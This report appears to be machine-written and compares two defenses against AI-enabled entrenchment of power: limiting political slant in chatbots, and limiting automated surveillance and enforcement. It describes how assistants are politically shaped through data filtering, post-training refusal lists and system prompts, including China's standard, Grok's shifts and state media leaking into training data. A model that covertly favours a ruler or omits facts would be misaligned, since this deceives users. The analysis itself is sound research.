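# Limiting AI indoctrination or limiting automated repression: which defense should come first

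## The two threats and what it means to put one defense first

Rulers can use artificial intelligence to stay in power by shaping what people believe, through the chatbots they consult for news and advice, and by watching and punishing people with few human agents. Governments, companies and campaigners who want power to stay widely shared could try to limit either use. Because their money, time and influence are finite, they have to decide which to limit first.

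A ruler could use a chatbot to influence what people want to do and automated surveillance to limit what they are able to do. For example, a student asks the national chatbot whether last month's election was fair, and it gives the ruler's account, as it does on every political question. Her brother, who marched last year, sets out for a new protest, but police stop him at the metro station because a camera has matched his face to a list.

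China's government is building both. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a national safety standard for chatbots and a companion set of test questions. The test set classes a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values. The study also describes a 2023 procurement document from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, that called for a camera platform able to monitor crowds in real time and trigger alarms. A chatbot tuned to pass the test would decline to help plan a march, and the cameras would report the crowd if it formed anyway. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what such systems can do, so the procurement document is better evidence of intent than of performance.

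Both threats could entrench a ruler or ruling group, making them very hard to remove by elections, courts, protest or defection. Either defense should protect distributed power, in which no person or small group can govern without the consent or cooperation of many others. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025), a problem profile for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that concentration of power through AI would probably reinforce itself, since those on top could use their advantage in AI to secure their position. If so, a late defense is worth much less than an early one.

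### How an assistant gets its politics

An assistant is a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, that many people use for information and advice. Ideological alignment means training or instructing an assistant to favor a political doctrine, ruler or party, or to withhold information that hurts them. AI indoctrination is the use of ideologically aligned assistants to change what a population believes. It works only if people consult these assistants and believe them.

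Developers shape an assistant at three stages, which Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare by cost, required access and depth of change. The first is pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Engineers filter that text beforehand, using keyword lists and blocked websites or a second model trained to recognize unwanted material. The model cannot produce a fact that the filter removes unless someone supplies it later. Filtering for political ends requires control of the whole training process and a great deal of computing power, but its effect is fundamental. Under the Chinese standard, providers are to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable information". A government can also influence models it does not control by filling the public web with its own material, which foreign developers also train on.

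Post-training comes next and turns the raw model into something that answers questions. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Other methods replace many of the human judgments with written rules. Whoever picks the raters or writes the rules can therefore shape the model's politics. China's internet regulator reportedly makes providers prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and fewer than 5% of permitted ones. The second requirement keeps the product useful, because people would soon stop using an assistant that refused everything,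 and it could then no longer influence them. Changes made in post-training persist, but they are shallower than those made by filtering, and further training can remove them.

The last stage is use, when the operator can place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation and run filters that check questions and answers. This takes minutes and little money. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok shifted toward its owner's political views after what appear to have been changes to its system prompt, and some of the changes also set off antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly amplified those leanings, and only two of 17 models were robust. Most assistants, then, will adopt a ruler's politics if their operator tells them to, even if the original developer never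 intended it.

The result may be silence or a slanted answer. When Ryan and colleagues showed Baidu's Ernie a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London and asked about it in English, the reply mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group. When they asked in Simplified Chinese, Ernie gave the official position and warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". A user who saw only the Chinese answer would have no sign that anything was missing.

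### The four steps of automated repression

Automated repression is the use of AI to find, track, rank and punish opponents with few human agents. A defense can limit any of these four steps.

To automate repression, a state first collects data. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries. It reports that the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the policing system in China's Xinjiang region, gathers biometric, medical, utility, location and communications records on the Uyghur minority. Much of the data comes from offices unrelated to policing. Moscow's Sfera system, for example, began as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition, and it draws on passport and public-service databases.

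Next the system attaches a name to a face, a phone or a license plate. Democracies do this too. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how US immigration agents in Minnesota scanned the faces of people they met with Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that searches several government databases. In China, some people who joined the 2022 protests against covid lockdowns had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, but police still traced them and visited them at home.

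Scoring, the third step, means deciding who counts as a threat, which is hard for a ruler to do accurately when real threats are rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Ten in a million is the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait the system looks for. The system will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. These harmless people wrongly marked as threats are false positives, and they leave only about one flag in a thousand correct. The operator can require stronger evidence before the system flags someone, but then it will miss more of the ten.

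This problem affects scoring but hardly affects identification. Anastasopoulos and Lian separate the two, and grant that AI can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect. In Moscow, many people who had joined earlier anti-government protests told reporters that police arrested them ahead of big holidays, before anyone had planned a new protest. The police could rely on identification alone, without predicting who might turn against the government, because past attendance had already given them a list. A government that doesn't mind detaining innocent people can also use very inaccurate scores. In Xinjiang, where the state does score people, simple fixed rules decide who is detained, and police had orders to follow the platform without question even though early versions misclassified people.

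The fourth step is action, which officers usually still carry out. In 2020 a Chinese police newspaper described how a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. But software can sometimes impose the penalty itself. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the covid health codes of bank depositors red to keep them from traveling to a protest, so nobody had to turn them back in person. Some authors fear this tool most, mainly because it could punish people without relying on anyone who might refuse to do it.

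### Three tests for a limit

A grave threat may still be a poor first target, because the available limits on it may be weak. Three tests help compare limits. A limit is decisive if compliance with it would by itself make entrenchment much less likely. It is verifiable if people outside the company or government could detect a breach. It is tractable if someone could realistically get it adopted and enforced.

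Limits often pass one test and fail another. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck, an algorithm that looked for welfare fraud, after a series of bias audits (structured tests of a system by someone other than its operator). That limit was verifiable and tractable but not decisive, because no ruler's survival depended on it. A ban on face recognition by Chinese police might be decisive but not tractable, because the Communist Party controls the courts that would have to enforce it. A company's pledge to keep politics out of its training data is easy to obtain but hard to verify as long as the data stay secret.

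Whether a limit is decisive also depends on how the ruler responds. Two tools are substitutes if more of one makes the other less useful, and a ruler who loses one will use the other more. They are complements if more of one makes the other more useful, so a limit on either weakens both. Propaganda and surveillance could plausibly be either. A ruler has less need to watch people who believe what they are told, which would make the two tools substitutes, but surveillance also reveals which messages work and on whom, which would make them complements.

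### Who could act, and where

AI developers have the most direct influence over assistants because they control all three stages of shaping. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests that AI companies publicly commit not to use their products as propaganda. These companies have less influence over policing, because much of the software police use is not theirs and is not very advanced. Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian use does not depend on highly capable models. Even the vendor of a surveillance product may not know how customers use it. Flock Safety, which runs license-plate cameras across the United States, cannot detect abuse by its own users.

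A legislature and courts that are still independent of the ruler can bind the police directly. Amodei points to a gap they could close in the United States, where it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public. This mattered little when nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and infer people's loyalties. A legislature that follows the ruler can instead exempt the police from limits, as Russia's 2022 statute on biometric data does for intelligence and law enforcement.

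Foreign governments can withhold chips, software and datacenters, or attach conditions to them. International courts can also rule against a state, although the state may not comply. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found for Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow's metro cameras had identified after a one-man protest, but Russia had stopped recognizing the court the year before.

Civil society groups can document and publicize surveillance and challenge it in court. Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* describes governments that secretly surveil protests, often without a clear legal basis, and then use the data in court against protesters. The group published a legal analysis to show how unreliable such evidence can be. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that publicity is itself a defense, because surveillance is powerful partly when people overestimate how much it detects.

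How much any of these actors can do depends on the country, and three settings differ enough to need separate treatment.

Democracies at risk of backsliding still have courts, elections and a press that can impose limits, but they may lose these institutions. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, and no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. The institute announced with the report that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic that year, including Italy and the United Kingdom. In democracies at risk, a limit adopted now could bind a future ruler who would never agree to it.

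States that import their technology depend on foreign suppliers for cameras, chips and often AI assistants. China is the largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, and a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make the leading models. Outsiders therefore have some leverage over these governments, unless another supplier steps in when one cuts them off.

Closed autocracies with their own AI industry are the hardest case, and China is the chief example. Its government controls the developers, the police and the courts, so any defense depends on what foreign governments can withhold. The boundaries between the settings are rough. Russia built Sfera at home, but V-Dem classifies the country as an electoral autocracy, a regime whose elections are not free and fair. More people live in the two autocratic settings than in the democratic one. The analysis site Re: Russia puts 3.8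 billion people in electoral autocracies and 2.3 billion in closed ones.

### Why anyone has to choose

A country could try to limit both tools at once, and Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" and asks for a taboo against both. But few people are working on these problems, and political opportunities are limited. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people who work on the concentration of power through AI, and fewer who do so full time. By comparison, about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems themselves aligned and under control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. A legislator who spends a session on a police camera bill may not get to pass another on chatbots, and a government that sells chips abroad can attach only so many conditions before the buyer looks elsewhere. Putting one defense first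 means giving it the next researcher, bill or concession, while the other waits and may lose its chance.

Few authors offer an explicit ranking to guide that choice. Amodei ranks the actors to worry about, with the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last of four, but does not rank surveillance against propaganda. The Strategist, the Australian institute's commentary site, likewise treats surveillance and censorship as parts of one problem of government abuse. Hadshar reports that experts disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or "epistemic interference" matters most. Epistemic interference is the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate, and would include indoctrination by assistants. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, Hadshar suspects that such interference may become irreversible early, but found surprisingly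 little analysis of how it would happen or how to stop it.

Anyone who wants a ranking must therefore reconstruct it mostly from arguments made for other purposes. Those arguments point to three different answers: limit the politics of assistants first, limit surveillance and enforcement first, or instead limit who controls the AI that powers both.

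## The case for limiting the ideology of AI assistants first

The main reason to limit the ideology of AI assistants first is that indoctrination works earlier than surveillance and punishment. It affects whether people want to act against a ruler, while surveillance and punishment stop them from doing so.

Three other claims add to the case. Assistants can influence ordinary citizens and also the soldiers, judges and officials who carry out a ruler's orders. Their influence crosses borders, because people in one country use assistants that companies in another have trained on text from everywhere. It also happens inside routine answers, without arrests or newspaper closures, so there is no visible moment at which to object. If all this is right, a limit on ideological alignment could be decisive, and it would have to come early, before beliefs had changed so much that few people still wanted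 it. The sources for these claims do not compare them with the case against surveillance, so the ranking is a reconstruction.

### Ruling by managing information

The idea that belief can replace force owes much to *Spin Dictators* (2022), by the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman. They argue that the typical dictator has changed. Hitler, Stalin and Mao ruled through violence, fear and an official ideology. "Spin dictators", such as Vladimir Putin in his early years as president, hold elections, avoid mass violence and distort the news to appear competent. Most of their citizens do not want to rebel.

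An earlier article, Guriev and Treisman's *Informational Autocrats* (2019), models the mechanism as a game. A small educated elite can observe whether the ruler is competent, but the public cannot. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it revolts. The ruler can pay for propaganda, censor the elite or buy its silence, but money spent on silencing the elite cannot also support living standards. Manipulation works best at middle levels of development, because repression is often cheaper in poor countries and the elite is usually too large to silence in rich ones.

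In this model, whether manipulation works depends largely on how easily the state can monopolize the media. That would be easier in a country where most people put their questions to one or two assistants than in one with dozens of newspapers and channels, so assistants could make manipulation work in places where it now fails.

To document the change, Guriev and Treisman collected data on rulers of nondemocracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. More than ten political killings a year occurred under 62% of those who took power in the 1980s, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who took power in the 1970s to 16% of those who did so in the 2000s.

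Dictators clearly became less violent, but it doesn't follow that propaganda is what now keeps them in power. Guriev and Treisman think trade links, the human rights movement and the spread of education probably contributed to the decline in violence. They also note that many rulers now prefer short detentions to long sentences, and that surveillance technology helps rulers find troublemakers before they act. Better surveillance could therefore explain part of the fall in prisoner numbers.

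Their survey evidence bears more directly on belief. In Gallup polls, university graduates in authoritarian states approved of their leaders less than other people did, which was not true in established democracies. Graduates were also more aware of censorship. In countries with little press freedom, they were up to 8 percentage points less likely than others to say that the media were free. This fits the claim that manipulation often goes unnoticed, although the gap is modest.

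The same data weaken the claim about judges and officials, who mostly belong to the educated group that propaganda convinces least. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reaches a similar result with a theoretical model in which better-informed people receive less politically tilted answers from AI. Assistants might persuade professionals better than television does, because professionals use them all day for work, but that is a conjecture. Ordinary soldiers and police officers seem more likely to be persuaded.

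Russia is the main counterexample to the thesis. Guriev and Treisman wrote the book before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as Patrikarakos pointed out in his review for *The Spectator*. In Meduza's interview *Putin's 'fear dictatorship'* (2023), Treisman said that Russia had become a "fear dictatorship" with some manipulation left over, because Putin had lost faith in the subtler methods. Putin also depended more on the army and the secret services than before, and found them harder to control, as the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny had just shown. A ruler who governs by force still has reason to care what his enforcers believe. But Putin stayed in power after he stopped trusting manipulation, so a limit on indoctrination may not be enough by itself.

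Most of the rulers whom Guriev and Treisman describe want to look competent and have no elaborate doctrine to impose. An assistant could serve such a ruler without any ideology in the usual sense, by blaming a recession on foreigners or leaving out a corruption case. A limit on assistants would therefore have to cover favoritism toward the people in power as well as doctrine.

### State media in the training data

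The best evidence that political influence over assistants crosses borders comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The paper reports six studies of whether governments that control their press already influence assistants they do not control.

The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

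The matching documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team counted copied text on both sides, the ratio fell to 12 to one. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still take in most of the material.

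Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the second study tested these models indirectly. The team gave them the first half of each of 1,000 phrases, all 20 words long and typical of state media. Each model completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This was at least as often as the models completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, which suggests that their training data included state media text.

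In the third study, an experiment, the team trained versions of Llama 2 13b, a small open model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 more documents. One version got scripted news, another got state-controlled but unscripted news on the same topics, and a third got ordinary Chinese web text. All three gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered that China was a democracy. The effect carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, and training on scripted news also affected answers in English.

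If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions. The team then tested more models, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favorable in 68.8% of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English.

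The fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In its sample of political requests to ChatGPT from Chinese-speaking users, half were for text such as school essays or work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slanted assistant can therefore reach people who never asked it for a political view, including those who read the text it writes.

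The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The team asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, using roughly 134 prompts per country, in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more likely the models were to answer more favorably in the local language than in English. In countries with a very free press, the two answers were about equally favorable or the local one was slightly more critical. The pattern held when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it did not appear for questions about other countries.

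Only the Llama experiment shows cause and effect, because it is the only study in which the team changed the training data and measured the result. But the scripted news came last in training, and models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last, so commercial training might produce a weaker effect. The comparisons between Chinese and English show that commercial models answer differently in the two languages, but not why. Chinese text without state influence may also be more favorable to China, and training on ordinary web text did push Llama in that direction. The 37-country result is a correlation. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

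The percentages measure how often one answer was more favorable than another, not by how much, so a high figure could reflect many small differences. They also cover only what models write, and persuasion experiments are needed to measure how much such answers change readers' minds.

The commercial models in the paper are now old, but newer ones behave much the same. Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the core studies on current models and found that answers tended to be more favorable where the press was less free. The correlation across 38 countries was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The new models completed the state's phrases far more often than the old ones. All of them were still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favorable of nine in both languages.

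DeepSeek's lead in pro-China answers suggests that deliberate shaping by a developer under government control has a larger effect than propaganda that enters the training data by accident. In the original paper, an earlier DeepSeek model gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. The accidental propaganda matters mainly because it reaches people whose governments have nothing to do with it.

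The leakage may get worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, assembled 118 million articles by state-owned or state-influenced outlets from web collections used in AI training. Among the English articles, the share from outlets with government-controlled editorial lines rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent jump came from independent public broadcasters blocking web crawlers while controlled outlets mostly allowed them. Publishers that block crawlers to protect their work from AI companies may thus be increasing the share of propaganda in training data.

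However, the 93% is a share of state media of all kinds, which made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. The number also depends on which outlets count as controlled. In 2025, the database behind it moved the American agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

The problem is worse in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages came from controlled outlets. These languages have fewer independent sources for people to read and for models to train on.

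Assistants also search the web as they answer, which gives governments a second way to influence them. Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles and asked them about 251 disputed territories. Articles from one claimant's outlets shifted the answers toward its claims, and articles in English had the largest effect. A government can therefore influence an assistant after training, without access to the model, by publishing articles that the assistant is likely to find.

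### Deliberate shaping and China's rules

A limit on deliberate ideological alignment must cover all three stages at which developers shape an assistant. Ball and Hackemann rate the stages as follows (a model's weights are the numbers it learns in training).

| | Filtering before training | Tuning after training | Control during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights | The running system |
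| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Few actors can afford to filter training data, the deepest technique, so a limit on it would have to bind only a handful of companies and governments. Control during use is harder to limit because almost any operator can write a system prompt and change it as soon as inspectors or journalists start asking questions. A limit that covered only training would still allow system prompts, the cheapest technique.

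Chinese companies and authorities use all of these techniques. Ball and Hackemann report that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" as safe training text, and that in 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models and data. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

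The legal basis is a set of provisional measures from August 2023. They require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens state authority or harms the nation's image. By 2024, the internet regulator was reportedly requiring companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers, in addition to the thousands of prompts that a model had to refuse.

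The national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, and sets lower minimums. Its assessment methods call for at least 2,000 test questions, 500 questions that the model must refuse, and 500 that it must not refuse. Providers should also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The larger numbers don't necessarily conflict with these, since a regulator can ask for more than the minimum. In tests, at least 90% of a model's answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.

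A model must not refuse certain questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot have its assistant decline every political question. The assistant has to answer without harming the national image or undermining social stability, which are among the listed risks, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat the official account. Providers must also monitor what users type and set rules for suspending service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden content, which makes the assistant a minor means of enforcement as well.

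It is uncertain how strictly China applies these measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, although the text is meant to support the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion. Its American translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, say it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given how hard Chinese AI companies compete and how fast they update their models.

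China's rules can also affect users elsewhere. A company must follow them to sell in China, and making a separate version for each country is expensive. Ball and Hackemann warn that companies may apply the strictest government's rules to everyone. This is more a risk than an established practice, and American assistants are not available in China anyway.

### Audits, competition and education

Ball and Hackemann propose oversight, competition and public education. They do not want to halt alignment research, because its methods also stop assistants from helping terrorists or encouraging suicide.

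For oversight, they want developers to disclose their training data, methods and written policies, at least to independent auditors. They also want researchers to build standard tests for suppressed information and authoritarian leanings, which can be run without the developer's help. Waight and colleagues likewise ask for openness about training data. Disclosure would help most with leakage, which developers may not know about and have little reason to defend. It would help less in China, where the government already knows what the models have learned and wants them to learn it.

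Competition would let users switch to another model. Ball and Hackemann argue that no single model will ever be fully neutral, so people need a range of models, just as they need a range of newspapers. This works only if the models differ in what they learned, because if most of them train on the same web pages, they may share the same slant. Mixing propaganda from several governments also can't replace independent reporting. When Li and colleagues gave models the state media of every country that claimed a territory, the answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, which the study used as its standard of fact.

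The case for public education rests on studies in which short lessons made people better at spotting misinformation. A reader can check the text and source of a false news story, but it is harder to teach someone to notice what an assistant has left out.

All three remedies suit democracies best. A ruler who controls the auditors, bans foreign models and writes the school curriculum can block them all. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that the debate has not yet produced an answer for cases where the state is the malicious actor.

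### Can people just look elsewhere?

People who use an assistant also learn about politics from relatives, foreign broadcasts, other assistants and their own experience. Guriev and Treisman accept that a downturn is hard to hide from people who have lost their jobs. If citizens can check what an assistant tells them, indoctrination may fail even if no one limits it.

But people look for other sources only when they suspect that something is missing. Guriev and Treisman cite research on China by the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who found that people try to get around the block when a website is blocked, but not when it is merely slow or awkward to reach. An assistant that answers fluently and leaves out one fact causes even less friction than a slow website. Readers can also take a newspaper's name and reputation into account. But Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's coauthors, said in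 Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

The other source may also be compromised. A Kazakh speaker who distrusts the local news and asks an American assistant in Kazakh may get an answer partly shaped by Kazakh state media. Asking in English would probably help, but the people least able to do that are also likely to have the fewest other sources. The objection is therefore strongest in open societies with widely spoken languages and many assistants, and weakest where rulers already control most of the press. But in those countries, limiting assistants would leave the rest of the ruler's propaganda in place.

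### What counts as slant

Every assistant favors some views over others, because someone has to choose its training text, its raters and the questions it refuses, and no choice is neutral to everybody. So a demand to limit ideology can become a demand for one's own ideology. For example, the Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Its supporters can describe this as removing bias, while its critics can describe it as adding bias.

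Ball and Hackemann define misuse rather than neutrality. They count an application of alignment methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information. It is also misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors to the detriment of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. By this definition, China's refusal lists are misuse because they violate human rights, and so is an owner's secret adjustment of an assistant to repeat his opinions, because it serves his private interests.

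The human rights part is clear in some cases but disputed in many others. Virtually every state has committed itself to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the declaration lets states limit rights to protect morality and public order. The Chinese standard uses similar language, and its list of violations of socialist values includes subversion alongside terrorism and pornography. Many democracies would accept some of those entries and reject others. Ball and Hackemann themselves acknowledge that societies draw the line between free speech and punishable hate speech in different places.

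Private companies are a further difficulty because human rights law mainly binds governments. Ball and Hackemann note that the US Constitution may even protect a company's right to slant its own model.

The private interests part can be both too broad and too narrow. Most commercial assistants serve their owners' interests to some degree, and few users can see how they were trained, so nearly the whole industry would fail a strict reading. But a ruling party will insist that it acts for the public. The test also concerns deliberate misuse, so it would excuse the leakage that Waight and colleagues found in American models, whose developers don't seem to have intended to favor Beijing.

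Some narrower standards avoid the need to find a neutral point. One would require an assistant to give the same account of a government in every language. Waight and colleagues' method can test for that, but an assistant that flatters a ruler equally in all languages would pass, and DeepSeek comes close to doing so. Another would forbid developers and operators from secretly instructing or training an assistant to favor a named ruler or party, or to hide well-documented facts about them. This rule would not settle most arguments about bias or address leakage. But it would cover the conduct most useful to a ruler trying to entrench their power, and people who disagree about politics could still agree on whether someone had broken it, provided they could see the instructions and the training data.

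## The case for limiting automated surveillance and enforcement first

The main reason to limit surveillance and enforcement first is that automating them could remove a check on rulers, whatever the public believes. A ruler can stay in power even if most of the country thinks the last election was a fraud, as long as police arrest protesters and soldiers fire when ordered. The check has always been that this work takes many people, any of whom might refuse.

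A second argument is that few people will confront a dangerous government alone, so most wait until they see others doing it. If the state finds the first few protesters early enough, the rest may never act, even if nearly everyone wants the ruler gone. If either argument is right, a limit on indoctrination could work perfectly and still leave the ruler as secure as before. Amodei makes both arguments, but the ranking of the two defenses is again this report's reconstruction.

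### Orders that people can refuse

Autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and Amodei points out that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He argues that an autocracy with powerful AI would have no such limits. Two of the tools he describes would replace large numbers of people.

A fully autonomous army of millions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, could suppress dissent by following every citizen around. Amodei mainly fears that one person or a handful could use such an army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries about this in democracies as well as dictatorships. Democracies normally have safeguards that keep their armed forces and intelligence services from turning on the population, but a government might get around those safeguards with tools that need very few operators.

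AI could also let a government monitor everyone's conversations. Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic messages and produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including some who have never said so. Secret police once needed informers and clerks to compile much cruder lists, and any of those people could warn a friend or lose a file.

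These are forecasts about AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies. In January 2026 Amodei thought such systems might be only a year or two away, but could be much further off. He also noted that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. For now rulers need people, and past uprisings give some idea of how much people's power to refuse has mattered.

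In February 1986, some Philippine troops turned against President Ferdinand Marcos, and crowds of civilians surrounded them to protect them from attack. Soldiers and pilots still loyal to Marcos refused to attack the crowds. Their refusal helped bring down Marcos, who fled the country on the fourth day of the revolt after more soldiers changed sides.

Tunisia's army may have had the same effect in 2011 without disobeying an order. According to the political science site Good Authority, President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali probably never asked the army to fire on protesters, but most people believe it would have refused. A ruler who expects a refusal may not give the order. This check is hard to measure because counts of mutinies exclude orders that rulers were afraid to give.

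In Syria that same year, enough soldiers obeyed to keep Bashar al-Assad in power. Human Rights Watch (2011) interviewed 12 defectors from the army and the security agencies, who described orders to shoot at unarmed protesters. Anyone who refused risked being shot, and one defector reported seeing an officer kill two soldiers in the city of Daraa for refusing. Interviews with 12 defectors can't establish what share of the army was unwilling. But Assad did not fall until December 2024, so the refusals were too few or too scattered to remove him early on.

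Fear can also keep unwilling people in their jobs. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, some soldiers left because they would not take part in killings and torture, according to *Soldiers in Myanmar defect after the coup* by the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS). DIIS's *Police officers who oppose the Myanmar military coup* found that some officers who opposed the junta stayed because they feared prosecution, torture and the loss of their livelihood, for themselves and their families. They stayed even though some of their neighbors exposed them on social media and refused to sell them food.

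Rulers can also buy loyalty. *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (Tófalvi, 2013) uses data from 1990 to 2012 to examine whether autocrats keep armies loyal through money, privileges and recruitment that separates soldiers from the rest of society. These methods are expensive, and a rich, privileged army can become a rival. Automation would spare a ruler part of the cost.

Troops' refusal to carry out orders can restrain a ruler, but not reliably, and rulers have often overcome it without AI. Automation would make the most difference where troops would otherwise have refused, as they did in the Philippines.

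The Syrian interviews also lend some support to limiting indoctrination first. The defectors said their superiors had told them they would be fighting infiltrators and terrorists, and that they were surprised to find unarmed civilians. Soldiers' beliefs still matter, but they will matter less as machines take over enforcement. Which defense should come first therefore depends heavily on how far enforcement is from full automation.

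### Stopping a protest before it grows

Suppose 10,000 people in a city want the ruler gone. They differ only in how many others they need to see on the street before they go out. A hundred will go out regardless, 200 will follow once 100 are out, and so on. The last two columns of the table show the crowd's size after each group decides, the first if police do nothing and the second if they detain 50 of that initial hundred that morning.

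| People in the group | Others they need to see | Crowd if police do nothing | Crowd if police detain 50 of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |

Police reduce the crowd from 10,000 to 50 by detaining 50 people. Nobody has changed their mind about the ruler, but 9,900 people stay at home because they are waiting for others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the classic version of this model in 1978. In Leipzig in 1989, nobody stopped the crowd in time, and weekly marches against East Germany's government grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on October 9.

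The effect depends on whom the police detain. If they instead hold 50 of the last 9,000 people to join, 9,950 still turn out. Police therefore need to know who would join first, which is harder to learn than who is unhappy. Amodei thinks AI could help, because a system that followed billions of conversations could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". Such a system would produce many false positives, but a government willing to detain harmless people could still use it.

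Police may not need to detain anyone if surveillance frightens people enough. Suppose 100 people will protest regardless, and others will join only once they see enough people protesting. If cameras double the number each of them waits for, the group that would have joined at 100 now waits for 200, and the protest stays at 100.

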